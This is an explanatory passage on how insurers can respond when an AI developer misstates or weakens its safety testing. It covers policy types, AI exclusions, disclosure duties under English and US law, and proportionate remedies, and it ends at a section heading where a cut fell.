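# What insurers can do when an AI developer misstates or weakens its safety practices

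## How does an insurer come to rely on what an AI developer says about safety?

Liability insurance pays claims that other people bring against the policyholder, in return for a premium. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic buy it much as other companies do. The insurer has to set the premium in advance, and it normally does so by looking at past losses and inspecting what it is insuring. But an AI developer has few past losses, and an insurer can rarely inspect a model in depth. The insurer therefore asks the developer about its safety practices and bases the premium largely on the answers.

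Courts and legislatures have worked for centuries on rules for what should happen when answers like these turn out to be wrong. The rules grew out of disputes over ships, burglar alarms and company accounts. Almost none of the decided cases concern AI, so applying the rules to an AI developer's safety statements is an inference from settled law.

### The policies a developer buys

A developer buys several policies, each for a different kind of claim. Directors' and officers' liability insurance (D&O insurance) covers managers personally when someone sues them over how they ran the company, and it often covers the company too. Executives would turn to this policy if shareholders accused them of making misleading statements about safety testing. One part of it, Side A cover, pays managers directly when the company is unable or not allowed to cover their losses.

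Technology errors and omissions insurance (tech E&O) covers customers' claims that a product or service failed them. Developers limit this exposure by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what a customer can recover at the fees it paid over the previous twelve months, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) by CSIS, a research institute in Washington. Cyber insurance covers break-ins and data leaks. Commercial general liability insurance covers bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT have sued OpenAI, and a claim like theirs is primarily for bodily injury.

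Most of these policies never mention AI, so an insurer may have to pay for an AI loss that nobody priced, because nothing in the wording excludes it. Insurers call this "silent" cover. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and lists D&O, tech E&O and cyber among the older lines where cover for AI losses is silent. It relies on marketing pages and public filings, so it shows what insurers say they cover, which may differ from what they would pay. It places "AI-washing", meaning exaggeration about a company's own AI, outside ordinary insurance because insurers have long refused to pay for intentional acts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision)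 was in silent cover as of March 2026. Its lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells explicit AI cover and so has some interest in that figure being high.

Insurers can also cover AI risks explicitly, through AI-specific policies. Armilla, an agency that writes policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, covers models that underperform or produce false statements. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, agrees an accuracy target with the policyholder and pays if the model falls below it. AXA XL sells an addition to its cyber policy for companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not for companies that only use someone else's. According to CSIS, AXA XL excludes these companies because, unlike a company that controls its model, they can't show an underwriter how the model was trained and tested.

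### Cover in late 2026

Insurers are also limiting their cover for AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies, described in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). The widest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from the part of the policy that covers finished products. Lyons (2026) notes in *Arising Out of AI?* that ISO's definition of generative AI includes any trained system that can create text, images, audio, video or code. A retailer that accepts such an exclusion loses a small part of its cover, but a company whose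 only product is a generative model would lose nearly all of it.

More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. State regulators have approved over 80 percent of such requests, according to CSIS, which cites the technology outlet The Information. Some of the filed wording is broader than ISO's. W. R. Berkley's proposed clause bars any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone could remove cover. In July 2026 ISO's parent company, Verisk, confirmed that further exclusions, for AI agents, were in draft.

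However, an insurer that files an exclusion may not use it. AIG has said it has no current plans to apply the one it filed. Alana McMullin, an insurance litigator, told Jergler that it was too early to know what each insurer would do. That probably won't be clear until after a round of renewals.

The new AI-specific policies are small compared with the losses they might have to cover. Armilla offers up to $25 million per policyholder, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues think the largest businesses using AI will want ten or a hundred times as much.

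The leading AI developers have found only limited insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, arranged through the insurance broker Aon. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), which summarises the report, notes that it contained conflicting accounts of the amount. Even the highest figure is a fifth of the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay authors in a copyright settlement. Sellers's *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026) says that Anthropic's insurance did not cover the whole of that settlement. Both developers have reportedly considered using investors' money for settlements, and also setting up a captive, which is a subsidiary that insures its parent. A captive holds the company's own money, so no outsider shares the loss unless the captive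 buys reinsurance.

Anthropic warns in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it first sells stock to the public, that after a catastrophic AI incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity to cover the harm. Nolan (2026) quotes this passage from the filing, dated 26 October 2026, in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. The filing adds that Anthropic's current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. Lawyers draft such warnings to protect the company from later suits by investors and tend to list everything, so the passage is not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. But Aon's Kevin Kalinich, who is on the selling side, has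 also said that the market does not yet have enough capacity for the companies that provide frontier models.

An insurer still willing to cover a developer therefore has good reason to ask for a lot of information. Underwriters at Beazley, a London insurer, already require answers to a set of questions about AI governance as a condition of cover.

### The application

A broker usually approaches insurers on the developer's behalf. The application includes a form with the developer's answers, its accounts, its claims history and any supporting documents that seem useful. An underwriter, who decides for the insurer whether to take the risk and at what price, reads the application and asks questions, often in a meeting. An officer of the developer signs a declaration that the answers are true, and the insurer then quotes a price and terms. If the developer wants more cover than one insurer will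 sell, several insurers provide it in successive layers. They usually work from the same application, so one wrong answer can affect them all.

Underwriters' questions about AI are new and not yet standard. Trout and colleagues suggest asking how autonomous a system is, whether it only recommends actions or carries them out, who in the company manages AI risk, and what powers that person has. They also suggest reviewing logs of tests before deployment, logs of incidents afterwards, and the procedure for reporting near misses. Their suggestions are meant for companies that run AI agents, but an insurer can also ask a developer for its test logs, which show whether a model went through its tests.

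Trout and colleagues are sceptical about forms because policyholders often answer them incorrectly, sometimes through misunderstanding and sometimes on purpose, and because AI changes so fast that an annual form is out of date within months. They would prefer repeated technical testing, including red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Some insurers do their own testing, including Munich Re, which evaluated a mortgage-screening tool that it insures. But the depth of a test depends on the access the developer grants, which can be very little for the most capable models. CSIS cites a June 2026 analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers cannot evaluate frontier models at all because of restricted releases and worn-out public benchmarks.

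Some evidence suggests that underwriters know less than they think about how their policyholders manage AI risk. In a survey of the Lloyd's market, nearly half of underwriters believed that their policyholders managed this risk adequately, but in a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The two surveys asked different people about somewhat different things, so the gap between them is only suggestive. The Lloyd's Market Association, which surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025, described insurers as "remote to insureds' use of AI" and said that they collect little data on it when they underwrite.

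When an insurer can't verify a developer's answers about its safety testing, the developers with the weakest testing are the most eager to buy insurance, which economists call adverse selection. Once insured, a developer also has less reason to keep testing, which they call moral hazard. The insurer's main protection against both problems is that the law may release it from paying some or all of a claim if the answers were wrong.

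### What a safety framework contains

A developer's fullest account of its testing is usually its safety framework, a published document that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it will apply before training or releasing a model. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They differ in detail, but a typical framework lists a few abilities that could do grave harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or carrying out serious cyberattacks. For each ability, it sets out the level at which the danger becomes real, tests meant to show whether a model has reached that level, and the protections required for a model above it, for instance against theft of the model or misuse by customers. It normally also identifies who in the company makes the decision.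 The developer writes the framework itself and can amend it.

An underwriter may find the framework on the developer's website, or the broker may attach it to the application. The application form may also include a question about its contents, such as whether the developer tests each model for dangerous capabilities before release. Most of a framework describes what the developer intends to do, but a developer that answers "yes, always" is making a statement of fact, which the insurer can later compare with the test logs.

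### A worked example

Suppose a developer buys a claims-made policy for one calendar year, with a $50 million limit and a $3 million premium. A claims-made policy covers claims first made during its period, regardless of when the underlying conduct took place, subject to its terms. In its application, the developer stated that every release passes a full dangerous-capability test, but one release had skipped the test the previous October. In May, the developer weakens its safety framework. In August, one of its models causes an $80 million loss, and the claim arrives the same month.

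The limit is at the top of the AI-specific market, and even if the insurer pays in full, the developer still has to find $30 million. The example leaves three facts open because legal systems give them different weight: whether the person who signed the application knew about the October release, whether the untested model caused the loss, and what the insurer would have done or charged if it had known.

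The developer's sentence about testing is a representation, which is a statement made to the insurer before the contract that the insurer may rely on when deciding whether and how to insure. It must have been true when the developer made it. A policy might instead contain a promise, such as a clause requiring the developer to run the full test before each release while the policy lasts. Lawyers call such a clause a warranty, a condition or a covenant, depending on its wording and the country. If the developer breaks the promise, much depends on the consequences set out in the clause.

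In the example, the October omission makes the representation false, although the developer had promised the insurer nothing. Weakening the framework in May would break a promise to keep testing, if the policy contained one, but it can't make an earlier statement about past releases false. (A court might, however, read "every release" as covering future releases too.) In the example, the policy contains no such promise, so the rules on representations are the ones that matter. They come from statutes and court decisions, and apply even when the contract doesn't mention safety testing. But many American policies attach the signed application and declare it part of the contract, and lawyers can then argue about whether its statements are representations or promises.

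### When the insurer can act

The insurer has four chances to act. Before the policy starts, it can refuse the risk, raise the price or ask for the October test log without needing a legal ground. During the policy, it might hear about the change in May, but by then it is bound by the contract and can alter or end it only if the policy or a statute gives it the right. After the August loss, it has up to $50 million at stake and so its strongest reason yet to compare the application with the developer's records, which may well reveal an omission that nobody noticed for ten months. At renewal, it regains most of the freedom it had before the policy started.

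Four outcomes can follow. Rescission, which English statutes call avoidance, undoes the policy from its first day, so no claim under it is payable. A reduced payment leaves the policy in force but covers only part of the claim, commonly the same fraction as the premium charged is of the premium the insurer should have charged. Mid-term cancellation ends the policy before its expiry date but leaves earlier cover in place. Non-renewal is the insurer's decision not to offer a new policy when the current one expires.

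Under a claims-made policy, the timing of a cancellation can matter as much as the legal ground for it. If the insurer had validly cancelled in June, the August claim would have come too late to be covered, unless the developer had an extension for late claims. Cancelling in September would not affect that claim, and an insurer that wanted to avoid paying it would have to find grounds in the application.

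## What must the developer tell the insurer before the policy starts?

English law requires a business to disclose everything important about a risk before it buys insurance, even if the insurer doesn't ask. In most American states, the business mainly has to answer the insurer's questions truthfully. In the worked example, the developer's false statement about testing would let an insurer object under either approach. If the application had left out testing, an English insurer could still have objected to the October omission, but an American one usually couldn't.

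### The English duty of fair presentation

The *Insurance Act 2015*, which took effect in August 2016, requires a business to give the insurer a "fair presentation of the risk" before entering into the contract. A renewal is legally a new contract, so the duty applies again at each renewal.

The business must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, in a way that would be reasonably clear and accessible to a prudent insurer. Its material statements of fact must be substantially correct, while its material statements of expectation or belief need only be made in good faith.

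A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's judgement about whether to take the risk, or on what terms. This threshold is low. As Fearnhead (2025) points out in *The Insurance Act 2015*, the insurer only has to show that the facts would have influenced a prudent underwriter, who might still have accepted the risk. In *Berkshire Assets v AXA* (2021), a company had failed to disclose criminal charges against a director. The charges had nothing to do with the director's work for the company, and the prosecution was later discontinued, but the court still let the insurer avoid the policy. (To get any remedy, an insurer must also prove inducement, meaning that it would itself have acted differently.)

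A business that doesn't fully disclose a circumstance can still meet the first element if it gives enough information to put a prudent insurer on notice that it needs to ask more questions. For instance, a developer might write that one October release "followed an expedited test schedule". That is vague, but an underwriter ought to ask what the developer left out.

The requirement of clarity limits this approach. According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Insurance Act 2015*, the requirement is aimed at "data dumps", in which the insurer receives an overwhelming amount of undigested information, but an overly brief or cryptic presentation would also fail it. The law firm Clyde & Co quotes the Law Commissions, the official bodies that proposed the reform, as warning that a presentation without structure, indexing and signposting may be unfair. A developer that hands over thousands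 of pages of test logs, with the logs for October missing, would struggle to show that its presentation was clear.

The rule on statements of fact is stricter, because a false statement breaches the duty even if everyone at the company believed it. The statement need only be "substantially" correct, which means that a prudent insurer would not think the difference between it and the truth was material. If the October test had finished a day late and the model had passed, "every release passes" might be close enough. Since nobody ran the test, it is hard to see how the statement could be.

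### What an AI developer would have to disclose

No reported English decision settles which facts about AI safety are material. The Act gives three examples of what may be material: special or unusual facts about the risk, particular concerns that led the business to seek cover, and anything that people in that class of insurance and field of activity generally understand should be in a presentation. AI underwriting is too new for much general understanding to exist. But if a developer doubles its cover because its safety team is worried about a new model, that worry could be material under the second example.

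A skipped dangerous-capability test is probably material to any insurer that bases its price on testing. It is harder to judge whether a shortened test is material, because developers often revise their tests. An underwriter would have little interest in one retired benchmark, but would want to know that a developer had cut red teaming from two weeks to two days to meet a launch date. Any insurer in this market should already know that users sometimes get round a model's safeguards, but it would not know that a developer had found a reliable way round its own protections against helping to make biological weapons and had released the model without fixing the flaw.

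Warnings from staff can be material even when they turn out to be wrong. Under the Act, a "circumstance" includes any communication made to the business, so the warning is itself a fact, much like the charges in *Berkshire*. Researchers at a large developer constantly disagree about safety, and no underwriter would want every message. But a prudent insurer would very likely want to see a written objection to a particular release from the person in charge of testing it. It would also very likely want to know about serious incidents, and about near misses that revealed a weakness the developer hasn't fixed.

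Unless the insurer asks, the developer need not disclose anything that reduces the risk, anything the insurer has waived its right to be told, or anything the insurer already knows or ought to know. This last exception covers common knowledge and whatever an insurer offering that type of policy in that industry would reasonably be expected to know. It also covers reports that experts prepare for the insurer. If an insurer commissions red teaming and the testers find a weakness, it can't later complain that the developer failed to mention it.

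An insurer that covers AI developers could hardly claim to be unaware of an announcement like the one Anthropic made about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but it would not be expected to know about unpublished test results. Trout and colleagues describe the model as able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software, as Epoch AI, a research group, recounts in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Nothing suggests that Anthropic misled any insurer about the model.

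Suppose instead that a developer quietly shelves a model after it fails an internal safety test. The developer could argue that shelving it reduces the risk, because a model outsiders can't use is less likely to harm a customer. But staff may still be using the model internally, and the next one may share its faults. If the developer expects to release a successor built by the same methods during the policy year, the insurer has the better argument that the failure should have been disclosed.

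### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

For disclosure, the Act treats a company as knowing whatever its senior managers and the people responsible for its insurance know. Senior managers are those who "play significant roles" in deciding how to manage or organise the company's activities. The people responsible for its insurance include the risk manager, staff who collect data for the application and possibly the broker. A suspicion that someone deliberately avoided confirming also counts as knowledge, so an executive who suspects that a test never took place can't claim ignorance because they didn't ask. The company isn't treated as knowing confidential information that its broker learned from an unconnected client, such as a rival developer.

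In the leading case, *Delos Shipholding SA v Allianz Global Corporate and Speciality SE* (2025), the Indonesian navy had detained a ship insured for $37.5 million. Its owner was a company with one director, a Greek lawyer who signed whatever the family behind the company told him to sign. Three months before the policy was renewed, Greek prosecutors had charged him with belonging to an organised crime group and with involvement in drug trafficking. He denied the charges, which the prosecutors later discontinued, and nobody else connected with the company knew about them. The insurers argued that the company knew about the charges because its director did.

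The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Justice Males wrote that a director usually belongs to senior management, but only because directors usually make decisions, and this one made none. The senior managers were the family members who gave the instructions, whether or not they held a formal position in the company. In *UK Court of Appeal rules on fair presentation*, the law firm Duncan Cotterill describes the judgment as the first detailed treatment of "knowledge" under the Act at appeal level.

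By this reasoning, a head of safety at an AI developer who can block a release is probably part of senior management, even without a seat on the board. A safety adviser whom executives can ignore might not be. The answer may also depend on the type of policy. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, senior health and safety staff may count as senior management when a company buys public liability insurance but not when it buys professional indemnity cover. The firm adds that a company can sometimes agree with its insurer in advance on who counts, which would be sensible for a developer with an unusual governance structure.

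An engineer who skipped the October test would not be senior management, but the company also "ought to know" whatever a reasonable search should have revealed. That search can extend to information held by outsiders, such as a contractor that tests models. In *Delos*, the insurers argued that somebody should have asked the director whether he knew of anything that might affect the risk. The trial judge thought the question would have been pointless because the director had no part in running or insuring the ship, and the Court of Appeal accepted this. It also noted the lack of evidence that other Greek shipping groups asked their nominee directors such questions.

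By contrast, the people who test models know more than anyone about the risk the insurer is pricing. A developer that says anything about testing in its application should at least ask them for a list of releases and results. Industry practice would also be relevant, as it was in *Delos*, but a court may not accept that checking is unreasonable just because no developer does it.

*Delos* leaves open whether a developer is treated as knowing the truth if it asks the right engineer whether every release went through its tests and the engineer lies. The Act refers to what a search "should reasonably have revealed", which might mean what it ought to have revealed or what it would in fact have revealed. Lord Justice Males thought it might be unfair for a company to lose its insurance after making every reasonable enquiry, but he left the point for a case that depends on it. The explanatory notes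 cite an older case for the view that a search may not be expected to produce an employee's admission of negligence. A developer could rely on this if only the engineer knew that a test had been missed, but its argument would be weaker if the log made that obvious.

This affects only what the company failed to disclose. If the application states as fact that every release passes the test, the statement is incorrect even if the company did not know about the October omission.

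### When the insurer's questions narrow the duty

An insurer can unintentionally give up its right to information by asking too narrow a question. In *Clarendon Dental Spa LLP v Aviva Insurance Limited* (2025), the High Court considered a form on which the insurer Zurich had asked a dental company whether "you or any partners, directors or family members involved in the business" had been bankrupt or insolvent. The company answered no. After a fire, Zurich discovered that three other companies had gone into liquidation: two former partners in the firm that used to run the practice, and a former owner of the building.

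The judge held that the question covered only the policyholder and its current directors, so the answer was correct. He added that he would have resolved any ambiguity in the policyholder's favour. Zurich's fallback argument was that the policyholder should have volunteered the liquidations. The judge rejected this too, because a reasonable reader would take a question about certain people's insolvency to mean that the insurer did not want to know about anyone else's. Zurich had therefore waived disclosure of the liquidations. The form also warned applicants to disclose all material facts, but the judge did not think this general warning prevented the waiver.

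Scotland's Court of Session reached the opposite result under the same Act in *Wayne Stephen Gardner Young against Royal and Sun Alliance plc* (2019). Young's broker prepared a presentation using software that offered a menu of past problems, including insolvency, and selected "None". Four companies of which Young had been a director had become insolvent. The insurer replied with a quotation on several conditions, including that the "Insured" had never been declared bankrupt or insolvent. After a fire, Young claimed £7.2 million and argued that the insurer, by mentioning only the insured, had waived disclosure of his other companies' insolvencies.

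He lost, and lost his appeal in 2020. The law firm CMS explains in *Scottish appeal court upholds decision to avoid insurance policy* that the appeal judges did not regard the insurer's email as an enquiry. The insurer had finished assessing the risk and was making an offer that Young could accept at once. Before the appeal, Young had conceded that the missing information was material and that the insurer would have refused cover if it had known, so the insurer could avoid the policy.

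The two decisions are compatible. An insurer that asks whether "any publicly released model" has caused an injury in the past three years may well have waived information about older injuries and about models that only staff can use. But an insurer that quotes a price "on the basis that all models undergo pre-release testing" hasn't asked a question or waived any information. English insurers therefore take some risk when they send AI developers long, specific forms. Each question gets an answer that the insurer can hold the developer to, but it may also imply that the insurer doesn't want to know about whatever the question leaves out.

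### American law

American insurers have less choice, because in most states they depend on the questions they ask. An applicant that doesn't mention something it wasn't asked about usually keeps its cover unless it acted fraudulently. Marine insurance is an exception, because it kept the older duty to volunteer information. In a well-known statement of the general rule, William Howard Taft, then a federal appeals judge, held in *Penn Mutual v Mechanics' Savings Bank* (1896) that silence defeats a policy only if the applicant meant to conceal a fact it knew to be material. The justification is that an insurer writes the form, knows its own business, and can ask about anything it considers important. Most American disputes are therefore about whether an answer was false.

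California is an exception because section 331 of its Insurance Code (1935) lets one party rescind the policy if the other conceals something, even unintentionally. This rule could matter to the many AI developers with headquarters there, although which law applies depends on the policy's wording and on where the parties made it.

However, the Code's provisions on *Concealment* (2010) are narrower than the English duty. An applicant must communicate the material facts "within his knowledge" that the insurer has no means of ascertaining. The provisions don't require the reasonable search that English law does, so they may not cover an omission that only one engineer knew about. They also don't define whose knowledge counts as a company's. An insurer can waive its right to information by failing to ask about a fact that is "distinctly implied" in what it has already been told. For example,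 a Californian insurer that reads about an "expedited test schedule" and asks nothing further may have waived its right to the details.

California's test of materiality also differs from England's. It considers the probable and reasonable influence of the facts on the particular insurer entitled to hear them, while the English test uses a hypothetical prudent insurer. IRMI, an insurance publisher, describes a Californian case in which a trial court treated materiality as established partly because nobody contradicted the evidence of the insurer's own underwriter.

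Finally, an applicant in California need not share its own judgement, even if the insurer asks for it. A developer could therefore withhold its opinion that a model is too dangerous to sell. It would be harder to treat failed tests or a written warning from staff as matters of opinion, since receiving the warning is a fact even if the company disagreed with it.

Suppose the application doesn't mention testing, the insurer didn't ask about it, and no executive knew what happened in October. An English insurer could argue that a reasonable search would have found the omission. A Californian insurer would first have to show that the company knew, and in most other states the insurer would need evidence of fraud.

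### Is a safety framework a statement of fact?

The law treats statements of intention, which make up most of a safety framework, differently from statements of fact. In England, a statement of expectation or belief only has to be made in good faith. Section 3105 of New York's Insurance Law defines a representation as a statement of "past or present fact", so a statement purely about the future is not a representation. The California Insurance Code's provisions on *Representation* (2007) favour the insurer most, because they treat a statement about the future as a promise unless it merely expresses a belief or an expectation.

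This makes the wording of an answer very important. The table shows the likely result for six answers about the same test. It assumes that the developer skipped the test for one release last October and meant what it said about the future.

| Answer in the application | England | New York | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Every release passes a full test." | False | False | False |
| "Every release will pass a full test." | Acceptable as a good-faith expectation | Outside the definition | A promise |
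| "We expect every release to pass a full test." | Acceptable as a good-faith expectation | Outside the definition | An expectation, so no promise |
| "Our policy is to test every release." | True if the policy exists, but October remains undisclosed | True if the policy exists | True if the policy exists, but possibly concealment |
| "As far as our head of safety knows, every release last year passed." | Acceptable if the belief is honest | True if the head of safety did not know | True if the head of safety did not know |
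| "Every release last year passed except one in October, which we did not test." | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The answer about the developer's policy is likely to cause the most trouble, because it is literally true but gives a false impression. An English insurer could argue that the developer should have disclosed the exception. In New York, the insurer would have to argue that the answer implied the developer followed its policy, or that the question required a fuller answer. An underwriter can avoid this argument by asking how many releases the developer made last year and how many completed the test.

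When someone says they will do something, they imply that they currently intend to do it. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice*, an English case from 1885, company directors raised money by saying they would use it to expand the business, when they wanted it to pay pressing debts. The court held that the directors had misstated a fact, namely their intention at the time. By the same reasoning, a developer is not acting in good faith if it publishes a commitment to test every model after privately deciding to drop the tests.

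A published framework usually contains both statements of intention and statements of present fact. "We will not deploy a model above this level without stronger protections" is an intention, while "We evaluate every model before deployment" describes current practice and can be proved wrong by what the developer has done in the past. If the developer adds "we comply with our framework" to its application, it is stating as fact that it has done everything the framework required of it so far. In the worked example, that statement would have been false if the framework required the October test.

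How the framework reaches the insurer also matters. If the broker attaches it to the application, its contents are part of the presentation. If it is only on the developer's website, the developer has arguably made no statement to this insurer, but the insurer may still be expected to know what the framework contains. That would include any passage letting the developer make exceptions or amend the framework, so the insurer could hardly complain that it wasn't told about those powers.

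The policy itself can turn an intention into a duty. According to Mondaq, a legal news service, a clause in the policy in *Lonham v Scotbeef* (2025) required the policyholder to declare its trading terms at the start, trade on those terms, and take all reasonable steps to include them in all its contracts during the policy. The High Court read the whole clause as covering statements made before the contract. The Court of Appeal disagreed, and Fearnhead reports that the insurer did not have to pay because the policyholder had breached a warranty. A clause requiring a developer to declare its framework, follow it and apply it to each release would have much the same structure. Only the declaration would be a representation, and the developer would have to keep following the framework and applying it to each release.

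### What AI underwriters ask

Trout and colleagues want industry bodies such as the Lloyd's Market Association to draft standard application forms for AI risks. Besides providing the test and incident logs already described, applicants would state how much human oversight an AI agent has, how open-ended its tasks are, and whether it works alone or with other agents. They would also provide evidence that they can return to an earlier version of a system if a change goes wrong.

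Some insurers' existing questions are much cruder. Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications* describes a form on which Philadelphia Indemnity, an American insurer, asks what percentage of a business's revenue comes from "artificial intelligence software/services" and whether the business uses generative AI to produce original content. The form does not meaningfully define either term. Insurers may also fail to specify what period their questions cover, or whether they cover systems that the business gets from suppliers.

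"Human oversight" has the same problem. It could mean that a person approves each action before an agent takes it, that a person watches the agent and can stop it, or only that someone reads a sample of its logs once a week. Suppose an insurer asks whether all of a developer's agents operate under human oversight, and the developer, which reviews weekly samples, answers yes. After a loss, the insurer says it meant approval of each action.

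An English court would first try to work out what the question meant to a reasonable reader. If the question was still ambiguous, the insurer could not call the answer false if it was true on some reasonable reading. American courts also tend to read unclear insurance language against the insurer that wrote it. A weekly sample might be too little to count as oversight on any reasonable reading, especially for an agent that moves money within seconds, but the insurer would have to argue about the meaning of its own question. It could have avoided this by asking how often people override the agent, a figure that Trout and colleagues suggest collecting.

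The developer gets much less protection when the ambiguous words are its own. The English rule protects people who answer an insurer's questions, and a developer that writes "full dangerous-capability test" in its own presentation is not answering a question. If it sometimes runs a shorter version of the test, it should say what "full" includes.

The article in Law360 advises businesses to agree on definitions with the insurer and attach them to the application. It also suggests telling the insurer when a supplier won't provide information, and limiting each answer to a specific period so that later changes don't make it look false. An answer that describes the position "as of 15 November" is safer than one with no date, but it doesn't free an English developer from disclosing what happens after that date. If the policy starts on 1 January and the insurer commits itself on 20 December, the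 developer may still have to disclose a test skipped on 10 December. In both England and California, the developer can correct its application until the contract is made.

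## When can the insurer undo the policy, and when must it still pay part?

An insurer may still have to pay a claim after a false answer in the application. Suppose the developer in the worked example made its false statement about testing by honest mistake, and the insurer would have charged a premium of $5 million instead of $3 million if it had known about October. Under English law, the insurer would owe $30 million of its $50 million limit. In New York it would probably owe nothing, and in Texas it would owe the full $50 million.

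The results differ because courts weigh three tests differently. Materiality depends on how important the true facts were. Inducement, which American lawyers usually call reliance, depends on whether this particular insurer would have acted differently if it had known them. The developer's state of mind can also matter, meaning whether it lied, was careless or made a blameless mistake.

### What the insurer has to prove

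An insurer can satisfy one test and fail another. The October omission is probably material, but if emails show that this underwriter set the price before the application arrived and never read it, the false answer did not affect the underwriter's decision and the insurer has no remedy.

In England, section 8 of the Insurance Act 2015, *Remedies for breach*, requires the insurer to prove inducement, meaning that without the breach it would have refused the contract or agreed to it only on different terms. The official notes to the Act trace this rule to *Pan Atlantic v Pine Top*, a House of Lords decision from the 1990s. The insurer must prove inducement whether it wants a small reduction or wants to avoid the whole policy. However, Clyde & Co suggests that judges may now be more willing to find inducement, because they can choose a remedy that fits the seriousness of the breach.

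The insurer must also prove any allegation about the developer's state of mind. A breach is "deliberate or reckless" if the developer knew it was breaching its duty of fair presentation or did not care whether it was. According to the notes, not caring is worse than being careless. For example, an officer who asks for a list of releases and misreads it is careless, while one who signs without asking anyone, having decided that accuracy is the broker's problem, is probably reckless.

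The definition refers to knowledge of the breach, so knowing the facts may not be enough. A head of safety who knew about October, but honestly thought "every release" meant every major release, might only have been careless. That distinction could be worth $30 million to the developer. The Act gives the insurer the same remedies for a blameless mistake as for a careless one.

### What an English insurer has to pay

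Before the Act, English insurers had only one remedy, avoidance, even if the truth would have made little difference to the terms. Marsh's *Insurance Act 2015 Proportionate Remedies* (2016) gives the example of *Involnert Management v Aprilgrange* (2015), in which a luxury yacht worth €7 million to €8 million was insured for €13 million. After a fire destroyed the yacht, the court found that the insurers would have covered it for €8 million if they had known the truth, but still let them avoid the policy. Under the Act, the lower value would probably count as a different term, and the owner could recover up to €8 million.

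Schedule 1 to the *Insurance Act 2015* now sets the remedy. If the breach was deliberate or reckless, the insurer can avoid the policy, refuse every claim and keep the premium. In the worked example, the developer would bear the whole $80 million loss and would not get its $3 million premium back. But every remedy requires inducement, so even a developer that lied keeps its cover if the insurer would have written the same policy at the same price anyway.

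If the breach was neither deliberate nor reckless, the remedy depends on what the insurer would have done without it. An insurer that would have refused the risk on any terms can avoid the policy but must return the premium. The developer again bears the whole loss, but gets its $3 million back. This was the position in *Young*, the Scottish case about insolvent companies.

If an insurer would have agreed to the risk on different terms, it can have the policy treated as if it contained those terms. Suppose it would have excluded losses caused by any model that had skipped the test. The insurer then pays nothing if the untested model caused the August loss, and the full $50 million if another model did. If it would instead have offered a limit of only $20 million, it pays $20 million whichever model caused the loss.

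Some terms are harder to apply after the event. The insurer might say that it would have required the developer to run the missing test before January. The developer didn't run it, but might have if asked. The Schedule doesn't specify how a court should treat a policyholder that failed to comply with a term it had never seen.

An insurer that would have charged more can reduce the payment by this formula:

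payment = sum otherwise due × (premium charged ÷ premium that should have been charged)

In the worked example, the developer paid $3 million and should have paid $5 million, so the insurer owes 60 percent. The Schedule applies that percentage to whatever the insurer would otherwise have had to pay under the contract, so the policy limit is applied first. The limit reduces the $80 million loss to a $50 million claim, and 60 percent of that is $30 million. If the percentage were applied first, the insurer would owe 60 percent of $80 million, or $48 million, which is within the limit and $18 million more.

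The same percentage applies to every claim under the policy, including small ones that have nothing to do with testing. The insurer can also combine it with other terms it would have set, such as a lower limit. If the insurer would have charged $5 million and offered a limit of $20 million, it would owe 60 percent of $20 million, or $12 million.

The developer in the main example loses $20 million of cover because it underpaid by $2 million. At the correct price, its $3 million would have bought only 60 percent of the cover. But a developer facing an $80 million loss would much rather pay the missing $2 million, and the policy can give it that right. Airmic, a British association of risk managers, published a model clause for this in *The Insurance Act Sample Clause and Explanatory Note*. An insurer has some reason to refuse it, because a developer that understated its risk would then pay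 the proper price only if the insurer found out.

Similar rules apply when the parties change a policy partway through the year. Suppose the developer asks in April for cover for a new product and innocently misdescribes its testing. If the insurer would have refused the change, it can treat the policy as if the change had never happened, but must return any extra premium. If it would have charged more, it can reduce payments for events after the change, including payments under the original cover. In Marsh's example, a business adds a second property to its policy and pays £100,000 when the right premium was £125,000. The insurer then pays only £800,000 of a £1 million claim for the first property. If the developer's misstatement was deliberate or reckless, the insurer can end the whole policy from the date of the change and keep the premium.

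### Why American insurers usually pay all or nothing

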